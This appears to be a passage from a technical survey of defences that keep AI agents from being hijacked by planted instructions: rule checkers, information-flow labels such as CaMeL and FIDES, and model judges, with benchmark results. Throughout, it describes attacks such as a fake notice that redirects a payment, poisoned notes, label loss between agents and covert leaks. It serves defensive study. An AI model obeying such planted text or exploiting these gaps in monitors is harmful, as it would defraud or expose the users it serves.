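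Progent lets a model revise the rules after each result, so it could have picked the wrong account number at this point. In Sapien, the rule writer decides how to find the right number before the agent opens the mailbox, so a planted email can supply data for the test but cannot change the test. This protects the payment only if the test is good. A looser test that accepted an account number from any message in the search results would have let the payment to the attacker through. The stricter test would also have let it through if the attacker had taken over Brightwater's mailbox and sent an invoice from it.

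Some policies require the checker to track several possibilities at once. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward an invoice from a firm called Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Both subtasks begin with a mail search, and the checker cannot determine which search belongs to which subtask, so it keeps a set of configurations, each a pair (q, ρ) of a state q and stored variable values ρ. After two searches, two configurations have the same state but with the search results swapped. When the agent proposes to forward a message, the test "is this Acme's invoice?" holds in only one of them, and the checker discards the other. The reply to Bob then has to match the other search result.

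### Parts of the policy that come later

A request such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob" contains the address of the list but not the tasks, so the rule writer can't yet tell which actions they require. Sapien handles this by leaving a hole in the policy. The first version permits only one call, which fetches that page. The agent then has to ask Sapien to fill the hole, and the rule writer writes a new piece of policy from the text of the page. If the list contains two tasks, the new piece might permit only one forwarded invoice and one email to Alice.

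This exposes the rule writer to outside text, which Sapien otherwise prevents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who asks an agent to follow a page treats that page as part of the request, and that an attacker who can edit a to-do list doesn't need hidden instructions because he can add a task. The argument is convincing for a list that only the user edits. It is weaker for a shared document where strangers can comment, since the user did not mean to delegate anything to them.

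*AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks on agents succeed more often when the user delegates the choice of action to outside content, because the planted text can then pass for ordinary data. Progent and two similar systems kept the attack success rate at or below 11% even on such tasks, partly because their policies for many of them permitted only read-only tools. Those policies also prevent the agent from completing the user's own task if it requires a change.

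Python code can't check some conditions, such as whether a summary the user asked for is faithful to the original file. For these, a Sapien predicate can ask a model a yes/no question, showing it only the two texts it has to compare. An instruction planted in the file might trick that model into answering yes, but the damage is limited because the question can only add a restriction to the policy. The agent can still send only one email, and it still has to go to Alice.

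### Testing the policy against a hijacked agent

AgentDojo's usual score is the share of planted attacks that succeed, which depends on both the model's resistance and the checker's. In the aiAuthZ test, the models resisted every attack on their own, so the score could not measure how much protection the list of payees added.

Tiffany and colleagues take the model's resistance out of the test. They assume that the attacker already controls the agent and ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. For each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they proceed as follows:

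1. If the policy completely forbids a tool that the goal requires, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the attack sequence that comes with the benchmark, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo supplies such sequences.
3. Otherwise a model that knows the policy and the goal searches for a permitted sequence that works. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers decide the remaining cases by hand.

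The analysis of Sapien treats only the rule writer as trusted, and only while it works from text that no attacker controls. This means assuming that nobody has manipulated the rule writer and that it follows its instructions. It can still make mistakes, and these count against Sapien. The analysis assumes that all other models act in the attacker's favor, so every yes/no question gets the answer yes, and a hole that Sapien fills from tainted text permits every tool. It also assumes that the request really comes from the user and that the tools work as documented.

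Two other studies test the checker separately from the model in a simpler way. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the benchmark's attack call after the agent's first legitimate call. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes an attacker whom the model always obeys and who tries every variant of every attack in a library. Both use a fixed set of attacks, so a policy could pass and still permit a harmful sequence outside that set. The Sapien analysis is meant to cover every sequence, but it can also miss one where it depends on a model's search or a person's judgement.

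The researchers ran it on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, they paired each of the 97 tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 949 attacks. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks that can take dozens of steps, with more than 600 tools from 32 applications such as GitHub and Notion. It has no attacker goals, so the researchers wrote 212 that misuse the tools and data of the user's own task. For comparison, they also had a model write a tool list for each task. The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out.

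| Agent and rule writer | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, tool list | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, all 212 Toolathlon attacks | 86.4% | 93.4% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 40 Toolathlon attacks | as above | as above | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40 Toolathlon attacks | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 40 Toolathlon attacks | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
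| Claude Opus 5, 40 Toolathlon attacks | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

On AgentDojo, the tool lists left 13–17% of attacks possible. This is close to the 2024 paper's count, in which the tools for the task also suffice for the attack in 17% of cases. The same paper measured a lower rate, 7.5%, with planted instructions, presumably because the model did not follow all of them. Sapien reduced the share of possible attacks to 5–7%.

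Toolathlon is the harder test because a tool list can do little against attacks that need only the tools the task already uses. Sapien ruled out twice as many attacks there as the tool lists did, but a hijacked agent could still have carried out more than a third of the attacks. The smaller runs had only 40 attacks per model, so one attack changes a model's result by 2.5 percentage points, and the ranking of the four models is not very reliable.

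### Lost tasks, added time and refusals

With no attacker present, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a checker, depending on the model. Agents with tool lists completed up to two fewer. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the unconstrained agent's. On a 20-task subset, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it.

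The lost tasks often failed because of a wrong guess about data that the rule writer could not see. One predicate required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database had "London Luxury". A model judge refused to update the rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a one-time payment. In other cases, the policy left out a search that the agent turned out to need. For example, if the agent looks up Alice only after the payment, the Brightwater policy above refuses the lookup, and the agent cannot send the receipt.

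A crude policy can make an agent fail more tasks than a detailed one. A tool list must either permit a sensitive tool with any arguments or withhold it for the whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to carry out a to-do list sent by email. The tool list excluded the email tool to prevent a leak, and the task failed because the to-do list asked for a reply. Sapien left part of its policy to be filled in later, and once the agent had read the to-do list, the added part permitted an email only to the sender. On Toolathlon, agents completed more tasks overall with Sapien than with tool lists.

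The main cost is time:

| Average time per task | No checker | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |

Most of the extra time goes into writing the policy, which took 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon and 43–100 seconds on AgentDojo. Filling a hole took another 74–196 seconds in the tasks that had one. A user who asks for a two-line email will notice the delay, but on long tasks the agent makes up some of the time by taking fewer steps. In the Toolathlon tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the agent needed 19.9% fewer steps with it. Sapien shows the agent the policy, and the researchers think that the order it prescribes helps the agent plan.

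An agent recovers better from a refusal when it has another way to do the job. On Toolathlon, Sapien refused 233 calls, about two per task, and the agent resolved 84% of them within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien refused 54 calls in 388 runs, but the agent followed only 17 of these refusals with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals concerned the one change the user had asked for, such as the new amount of a scheduled payment. The agent then either repeated the same call or gave up.

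### The attacks that still pass

Of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depend on the meaning of a text. In one Toolathlon task, the user asks for a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants it to lead a student through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent compiles interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. In both, the agent writes the right kind of file to the right place, and only the content is wrong. A hijacked Brightwater agent could likewise send Alice the correct receipt with a message that asks for her password, since the policy does not restrict the text of the email.

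The analysis treats every model judge as deceived, so it may overstate the size of this group. A judge that resisted the attack would stop some of these cases, but not those that involve no tool call. For example, one AgentDojo goal only requires the agent to say a certain sentence in its answer to the user, and it accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark. Sapien also does nothing about planted text that persuades the agent to stop working, because that involves no tool call either.

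Loose rules account for another 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. The language could have expressed a tighter policy in these cases, but the rule writer did not produce one. Often it allowed a whole folder or GitHub repository instead of an exact path, so the attacker could change other files there. One AgentDojo policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Another named a parameter that the tool does not have, so the real parameter was unrestricted. Comparing the policy with the tool's published arguments would have caught this error, and the NOMOS compiler of Yu and colleagues makes this comparison.

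The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo come from unrestricted reading. When the request does not specify a source, Sapien often lets the agent read any source, because a tighter rule could block legitimate research. One attacker goal only requires the agent to visit a web address the attacker chooses, which a policy of free browsing allows. An operator can close this gap by restricting the read tools, but the agent then can't complete tasks that depend on pages nobody could have predicted.

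### Tools that run code

These checks work only when a tool's arguments show what the call will do. A payment tool's arguments show this, but for a tool that runs any Python program, the checker would have to work out what the program does. Searching the program's text for the attacker's account number can miss it, because the program can read the number from a file or assemble it from pieces while it runs. No procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program, so no checker can solve this problem completely.

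Other tools can be just as general without looking like it, such as the web requests that carried commands to the Medicare portal.

Tiffany and colleagues conclude that a policy engine works best when agents have narrow tools, and they suggest that future work could derive such tools from general ones. AgentDojo has no tools that run arbitrary code, but Toolathlon has a few. For the Toolathlon tests, the researchers removed the Python tool from all agents, including those without a checker, although a handful of tasks would otherwise have used it. They kept the tool that runs terminal commands and required Sapien to restrict the command itself, for example to grep, a program that searches text. The 64.6% on Toolathlon therefore applies to agents without their most general tool.

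## Checking where a recipient or a value came from

The account number in the fake notice about Brightwater's change of bank is as well-formed as the real one, so a checker that looks only at the value can't tell that an attacker supplied it. A Sapien policy can compare the number with the invoice, but only if the rule writer thought of that test for this request. Information-flow control is more general. It labels every value the agent handles with where the value came from and who may read it, and it refuses a tool call whose labels break a rule. Computer scientists have studied such labels since the 1970s.

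### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the value. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value.

If the agent derives a value z from two values x and y, z gets the combination of their labels:

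ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For the integrity labels T (trusted) and U (untrusted), T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection, because only someone who may read both sources may read a text made from them. By default, everything a language model writes gets the join of the labels on everything it has read, because no one can reliably trace which part of the input influenced which part of the output.

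The strict rule in Costa and colleagues' paper permits a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. For the $480 payment, the label to check is therefore

ℓ(payment) = ℓ(decision) ⊔ ℓ(payee) ⊔ ℓ(account) ⊔ ℓ(amount)

The decision and the payee's name come from the user's request, so both are T. The verdict depends on the other two values.

| Source of the account number | Source of the amount | Label of the payment | Verdict |
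|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice (U) | Emailed invoice (U) | U | Refused |
| Payee the user saved earlier (T) | Emailed invoice (U) | U | Refused |
| Payee the user saved earlier (T) | The user's request (T) | T | Allowed |

The rule blocks payment to the attacker's account, but also to the real account on the invoice, because both numbers arrived by email. Using a saved payee fixes the account number, but an attacker could still manipulate the amount by sending a forged invoice for $4,800. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator choose which arguments must be trusted. An operator could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount, capped by a fixed rule. The agent could then pay Brightwater's invoice without asking for approval.

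Reader labels can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written out of curiosity. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the checker won't let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own.

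### A planning model and a reading model

If the checker relies on labels alone, then once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, the checker refuses every later payment, because everything the planner writes after that counts as untrusted. To avoid this, designers keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into a planning model that has the tools but never receives untrusted content, and a reading model that processes that content without any tools. The reading model's answers go into named variables, such as "$email-summary-1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without receiving their contents.

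A planted instruction can no longer make the agent call an extra tool, but it can still corrupt the data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example of this gap from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead. The planning model then follows its original plan but sends the requested document to the attacker.

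### CaMeL

DeepMind's researchers closed this gap in 2025 with CaMeL, which adds labels to the split between the two models. It has three parts:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The reading model extracts data from untrusted text when the program calls it, and returns the data in a set format, such as an email address.
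3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It records which values derive from which others, and before each tool call it applies a policy to the arguments and their labels.

For the Brightwater request, the planning model might write:

```
brightwater = find_contact("Brightwater Plumbing")
mail = search_mail("Brightwater invoice")
invoice = ask_reading_model("Find the account number and amount",
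                            mail, output=Invoice)
receipt = make_payment(payee="Brightwater Plumbing",
                       account=invoice.account,
                       amount=invoice.amount)
alice = find_contact("Alice")
send_mail(to=alice.email, attachment=receipt)
```

The search returns the real invoice and the fake notice, and the notice may cause the reading model to return the attacker's account number. The interpreter does not need to detect this, because it has recorded that "invoice" derives from "mail", which outsiders wrote, so "invoice.account" is untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted account number blocks the payment, or the system can ask the user to approve it. If the program used an account number saved with the contact, that argument would pass the check.

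This program only makes one payment and sends one email, so an incoming email that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox has no effect on it. Untrusted data can decide which branch of a program runs (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*), but it cannot add a branch that the planning model did not write.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. It completed 49, although DeepMind's paper had claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". In 22 tasks, the planning model wrote a program that did not do what the user had asked. Most of the other 26 failures were refusals. The researchers expect a stronger planning model to write fewer wrong programs, but it would not necessarily avoid the refusals, because some tasks require an untrusted value in a sensitive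 place.

*CaMeLoT* also describes a way to catch some policy violations earlier. CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so a program may do most of its work before a policy stops it. The extension translates the program into a set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can repair the program. The method covered 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The rest depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently open a shared file.

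### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model writes the program before it receives any data. FIDES, the system in Costa and colleagues' paper, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner receives each result before choosing the next call. Code between the tools and the planner compares the label of each field in a result with the conversation's current label. If adding a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the code replaces that field with a variable name. Otherwise, it leaves the field visible. In a list of emails, the planner might receive the dates and the verified senders but only variable names for the subject lines and bodies.

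The planner can pass the variable holding a hidden value to a tool unchanged, or ask a reading model a question about the value and receive the answer in a new variable. It can also reveal the value to itself, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the checker refuses consequential calls from that point on. Revealing the value does no harm if the agent only has to report on it.

FIDES can also consider how much information an answer can carry. A yes/no answer carries one bit, while free text can carry a whole set of instructions. A policy may therefore let the planner see and act on a yes/no answer from an untrusted email. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event if there is one. The reading model answers "true", which the planner may see. It then extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes that variable to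 the calendar tool. An attacker could still get a bogus meeting into the calendar, but could not turn the task into a payment.

In May 2025, Costa and colleagues published tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. "Labels only" is an ordinary planner that sees all data but whose calls go through the same checks.

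| Tasks | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, labels only | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no checks | o1, labels only | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Hiding data in variables recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel tasks. Most travel tools are allowed to run even in an untrusted conversation, so there the variables only made the planner's work harder. GPT-4o often confused variable names or revealed data it did not need, while o1 handled the variables better. In many of the banking failures, the checker was working as intended. When the user asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, the checker refused the payment.

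With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 planted attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner. A list of permitted tools reduced this to 20. FIDES reduced it to 21 when it hid data without checking calls, because the planner could still reveal a planted instruction and follow it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. It can count an attack as successful when the agent proposes the call, even if the checker then blocks it.)

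Two choices in the test make the zero less impressive. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has no such list of future attacks. Their payment rule was also looser than the strict rule above. It checked only that the planner had decided to pay in a trusted conversation, and ignored the labels on the arguments. The redirected Brightwater payment would pass, because the planner decides to pay at the user's request and the reading model then supplies the attacker's account number in a variable. The strict rule would refuse that payment, but it would also refuse ordinary invoices, so the completion rates in the table would probably be lower.

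The planner in FIDES gets no information about the rules until it breaks one. Kolluri and colleagues later built PRUDENTIA, an agent on top of FIDES, and gave the planner the labels and the policy for each tool. The planner must also justify revealing a variable before doing so. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

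### Who assigns the labels

All these guarantees depend on correct labels and sensible policies. If anyone can edit a file that carries a trusted label, an attacker can use it to get past the checks. DeepMind's researchers list the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation of CaMeL, and Willison is nervous about any design that leaves this work to end users.

Microsoft addresses this by having the tools supply the labels. Working with GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, it changed the server that connects agents to the site. The server now labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This is enough to stop a known attack in which a stranger posts a request in a public repository asking the agent to publish something from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its conversation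 counts as untrusted and as containing private data, so the policy forbids it to post in public. For tools that don't supply labels, Microsoft suggests cautious defaults, such as treating results from the open internet as untrusted and results that require a login as private. Support for the labels in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and does not yet cover all tools.

These defaults are crude. Anyone who can write to a private repository, including a contractor or an attacker using a colleague's account, can put text there that the agent will treat as trusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run a document through a detector for planted instructions and upgrade it to trusted if it passes. They warn that this weakens the guarantee, making it only as reliable as the detector.

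Labels can also be too cautious. They only become more restrictive as values combine, so a long task can end with everything untrusted and readable by no one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and proposes several remedies. Labels could measure how much of a source reached a result, not just record that some of it did. Systems could label smaller pieces of the planner's input separately. Authenticated sources could also get less restrictive labels. If Brightwater signed its invoices digitally, the checker could trust the account number on the real invoice and still reject the one in the fake notice, unless the attacker had stolen Brightwater's signing key.

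### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

A CaMeL program, like CapLite's fixed sequence of calls, cannot carry out a to-do list that the agent first has to read. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and over 40% of its banking and chat tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the program has to handle whatever might appear after every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting, which shows that planning in advance is possible for some of this work. But the planning model has to write a much longer program. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

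Other designs let the agent decide more as it goes. FIDES can reveal the to-do list, but it then refuses the payments and other changes that the list asks for. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse the list, which makes it trusted, so one approval covers ten tasks. This works if the user reads the list carefully. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the ban on tools for a model that has read untrusted text. The model's labels limit which tools it may call, so it could still search public pages but not send money.

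### Labels lost between agents

Many systems now use a lead agent that hands parts of a task to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this can remove the labels. In their test, a lead agent had to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One helper read the applicant database, another sent messages, and all three agents ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The lead agent correctly treated the text from the database as untrusted, but then pasted it into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, and its planning model added the outside email to the program.

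The remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and to pass the labels along with the data. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with a new protocol that applies this remedy. The leak was rare in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it could deliberately exploit it. The protocol also reduced the number of tasks completed, though by less with the strongest models. The tests left out all policies on arguments, so these figures cover only attacks that change an agent's steps, not those that swap an account number.

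Private information can also escape without any labelled value leaving the system. Suppose an agent opens one web page if a confidential report shows a loss and another if it shows a profit. Whoever runs the pages learns the result, even though the agent sends no text from the report. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read anything private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest in systems where data can act as instructions, and that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

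### Mistakes with trusted data

An agent can make a wrong call even when the integrity labels show that no outsider could have influenced it. For example, if the Brightwater agent sends the receipt to Alice's whole team, using addresses from the user's own address book, the labels mark every value and the decision as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover an agent that misunderstands its task when nobody is attacking it.

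Reader labels help only if the operator applies them strictly. The email rule in the FIDES tests allows a message if all recipients may read its contents or if the planner was in a trusted conversation when it decided to send the message. The receipt to the team meets the second condition, so the rule allows it. A rule that required both conditions would stop that email, but it would also stop the one to Alice unless someone had already listed her as a reader of the user's payment receipts. The labels do not record that the user named only Alice.

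An optional part of Nikolaou and colleagues' system is a step towards supplying such facts. A model reads the user's request and proposes requirements from a fixed set of forms, such as "this action must happen" or "no other changes are allowed". Ordinary code rejects malformed proposals and checks the program against the remaining requirements.

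## Models that judge whether an action serves the request

Labels and code can't check some requirements, such as whether a summary of the Brightwater invoice is fair. A model judge can try to check them because it reads the request and the proposed action as text and judges each case individually.

Company policies contain many such requirements. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the airline policy of τ²-bench into 43 requirements. A checker can test 14 from the arguments of the proposed call, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. Another ten need the result of an earlier lookup, which a stateful rule can supply. The remaining 19 depend on what the customer and the agent said to each other, such as whether the customer agreed to the booking after seeing its details. Palumbo and colleagues' Datalog rules for this airline search the messages for keywords, and Kang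 and colleagues point out that such a search fails when a customer agrees in other words.

### Inputs, question, verdict and feedback

Before a proposed call runs, ordinary code gives the judge the call, the request or written rule to compare it with, and a question, such as whether the call serves the request. The judge returns a verdict, usually allow or refuse, and often adds a sentence of explanation that the planner can use to correct itself.

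The judges in this section evaluate one action at a time, unlike those that assess a whole run. They also work separately from the planner, even when both use the same underlying model. The designer's main choice is what the judge may read besides the action. The conversation, the planner's reasoning and the results of earlier tool calls all contain useful facts, but an attacker may have written some of that text.

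### Only the proposed action

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that Google added because the planner has to read untrusted web pages. It works in four steps:

1. The planner reads the page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart.
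2. The critic receives metadata about the action but none of the unfiltered web content.
3. It decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and makes a new plan. If its attempts keep failing, it can return control to the user.

The design borrows from CaMeL and from Willison's split between a planning model and a reading model. Parker claims that web content cannot poison the critic directly. It could still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner has read the page and chooses the details of the action. The announcement does not list which details count as metadata. If they include the text that the agent is about to type, an attacker's words could reach the critic through the planner; if they don't, the critic cannot judge that text. Either way, the critic cannot decide whether an email fairly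 summarises a web page, because it never receives the page.

Google has tested these defences with automated systems that build malicious sites to derail the agent. Parker reports no results from the tests and no error rates for the critic.

### Chrome's limits on sites

A hijacked browser agent is dangerous partly because the user is already logged in to many sites. Chrome therefore also limits which origins (roughly, websites) the agent may use for a task. The agent may read from some origins, and may both read and act on others. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients delivered, the recipe site could be read-only, while the agent would need to click and type on the grocer's site.

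A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. If an advertisement from an unrelated origin appears within a relevant page, Chrome doesn't show it to the model. Before the planner can open a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant. Ordinary code also limits model-written web addresses to known public ones, because an agent could otherwise leak private data by putting it in an address. The first version was simpler than this design and tracked only the origins on which the agent may act.

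Site limits can stop a hijacked agent from carrying data to an unrelated site, even if the critic approves the individual click. They can't stop a wrong action on a permitted site, such as a payment to the wrong account through the user's own bank. For those cases, Chrome relies on the critic and the user. Code prompts the user to confirm before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" for permission before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, which doesn't guarantee that it always will.

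### The conversation and written rules

Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, offers a judge that receives more information. Its semantic governance policies entered public preview on 29 June 2026, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model and sends any proposed tool call to a policy engine. The engine's judge also receives the user's current prompt, the chat history, a list of the available tools and the organisation's rules, according to Google Cloud's *Overview*.

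The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules, and the call must pass both checks. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent proposes to send an email, the call should fail the first check. If a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75 and a customer asks for an $89 refund, the call should fail the second check even though it matches the request. The user-intent check is on by default and needs no written rules, but an operator can switch it off.

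A judge that reads the conversation can follow changes to a task. Suppose the Brightwater user writes a minute later, "Actually, copy the whole team in." A judge that had only the first request would refuse the email to the team, even though the user has now asked for it.

Administrators write the rules in plain English, and the judge applies them as written. This avoids the errors that AWS's tool or the NOMOS compiler can make when turning rules into code. But the judge may interpret a rule differently from one call to the next. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warned that the verdicts "may vary" and recommended reviewing them before enforcing anything, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*.

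That report also describes an example from Google in which a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's one rule is that, until the earnings release, quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses.

| Proposed action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The recipient is inside the company |
| Email them to an outside investor | Refuse | The written rule forbids it |
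| Delete draft forecasts because of hidden text in a document | Refuse | The user did not ask for it |

The judge can apply this rule only if it has the date of the release. Sehrawat advises operators to put such facts in the agent's system instructions, the standing text that the operator gives the model. Google Cloud recommends writing rules with exact limits such as "$1000" and advises against phrases like "Try to avoid".

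An operator can test the rules in a dry run, in which the engine records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* includes a sample record of one refund check, which used 1,859 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), almost all of them input. According to the guide, the engine does not support streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. A streamed response may get no verdict, so an operator who wants every call checked must switch streaming off. The documentation gives no error rates for either check.

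### The agent's reasoning

A call shows the agent's intended action but not the reason for it. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, is a judge that also reads the planner's written reasoning and looks for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's objective. In the redirected Brightwater run, the planner might write, "Brightwater has changed banks, so I will use the new account." The judge can then infer that something other than the request determined the account number. But the planner wrote this reasoning after reading the fake notice, so the reasoning may repeat the attacker's claim as fact. A planner may also leave out what actually influenced it.

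In *SafeHarness*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the core of LlamaFirewall to compare it with their own system. Their version combined a filter for known attack phrases with a model that audits the agent's reasoning. They ran 200 tasks with no attack and with five kinds of attack. The tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark on which the correct response is often to refuse. The agents used DeepSeek-V3.2, and the tools were simulated.

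With a single agent in the ordinary loop, the rebuilt version reduced the share of unsafe runs from 51.2% to 46.8%. A safety policy in the agent's own instructions reduced it to 40.7%, and also did better than the rebuilt version in the other five combinations of agent design and model setting. The rebuilt version did not help this agent against attacks that came through tool results, where 44.6% of runs were unsafe without it and 46.1% with it. Because a competitor built the reconstruction, these results are weak evidence about Meta's product, but they show that adding a judge that reads the agent's reasoning is not enough to make an agent safe.

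Task Shield, another design, uses a more specific test. It identifies the tasks in the user's request, then checks whether each later instruction and tool call contributes to one of them. A mailbox search contributes to paying the invoice, even though the user never asked for a search. Sending the receipt to Alice's colleagues doesn't contribute to anything the user requested. The redirected payment is harder to judge, because a $480 payment to "Brightwater Plumbing" appears to contribute to the task whatever the account number is.

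### The full dialogue and a checklist

PolicyGuard reads nearly everything the agent has read. Kang and colleagues built it for customer service, where the customer and the agent may both be honest and the usual failure is a skipped step. The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call that would change the company's records. Calls that only read data go ahead without a check.
2. Code gives the judge the call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the history of messages and tool results. It shortens any message of more than 1,500 characters.
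3. The judge marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, and then passes or blocks the call.
4. If it blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing, for instance that it has not yet offered travel insurance.

A model wrote the checklists from the policy in advance. The researchers compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that 34 of the 43 requirements appeared exactly, eight appeared in part, and one was missing. The checklists also gave the wrong free baggage allowance for one group of passengers. Because of these errors, the judge treats the checklist as advice and the policy as the authority.

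With GPT 5.4 as agent and judge, the agent completed 44.2% of attempts at tasks that required a change when the judge had both the policy and the checklist. It completed 26.0% when the judge had only the policy, and 28.8% when the judge had only the checklist and any unmet item forced a refusal.

The main test used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The judge used the same model as the agent. For comparison, the researchers tested ToolGuard, which checks calls with code and does not receive the dialogue.

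| Agent's model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

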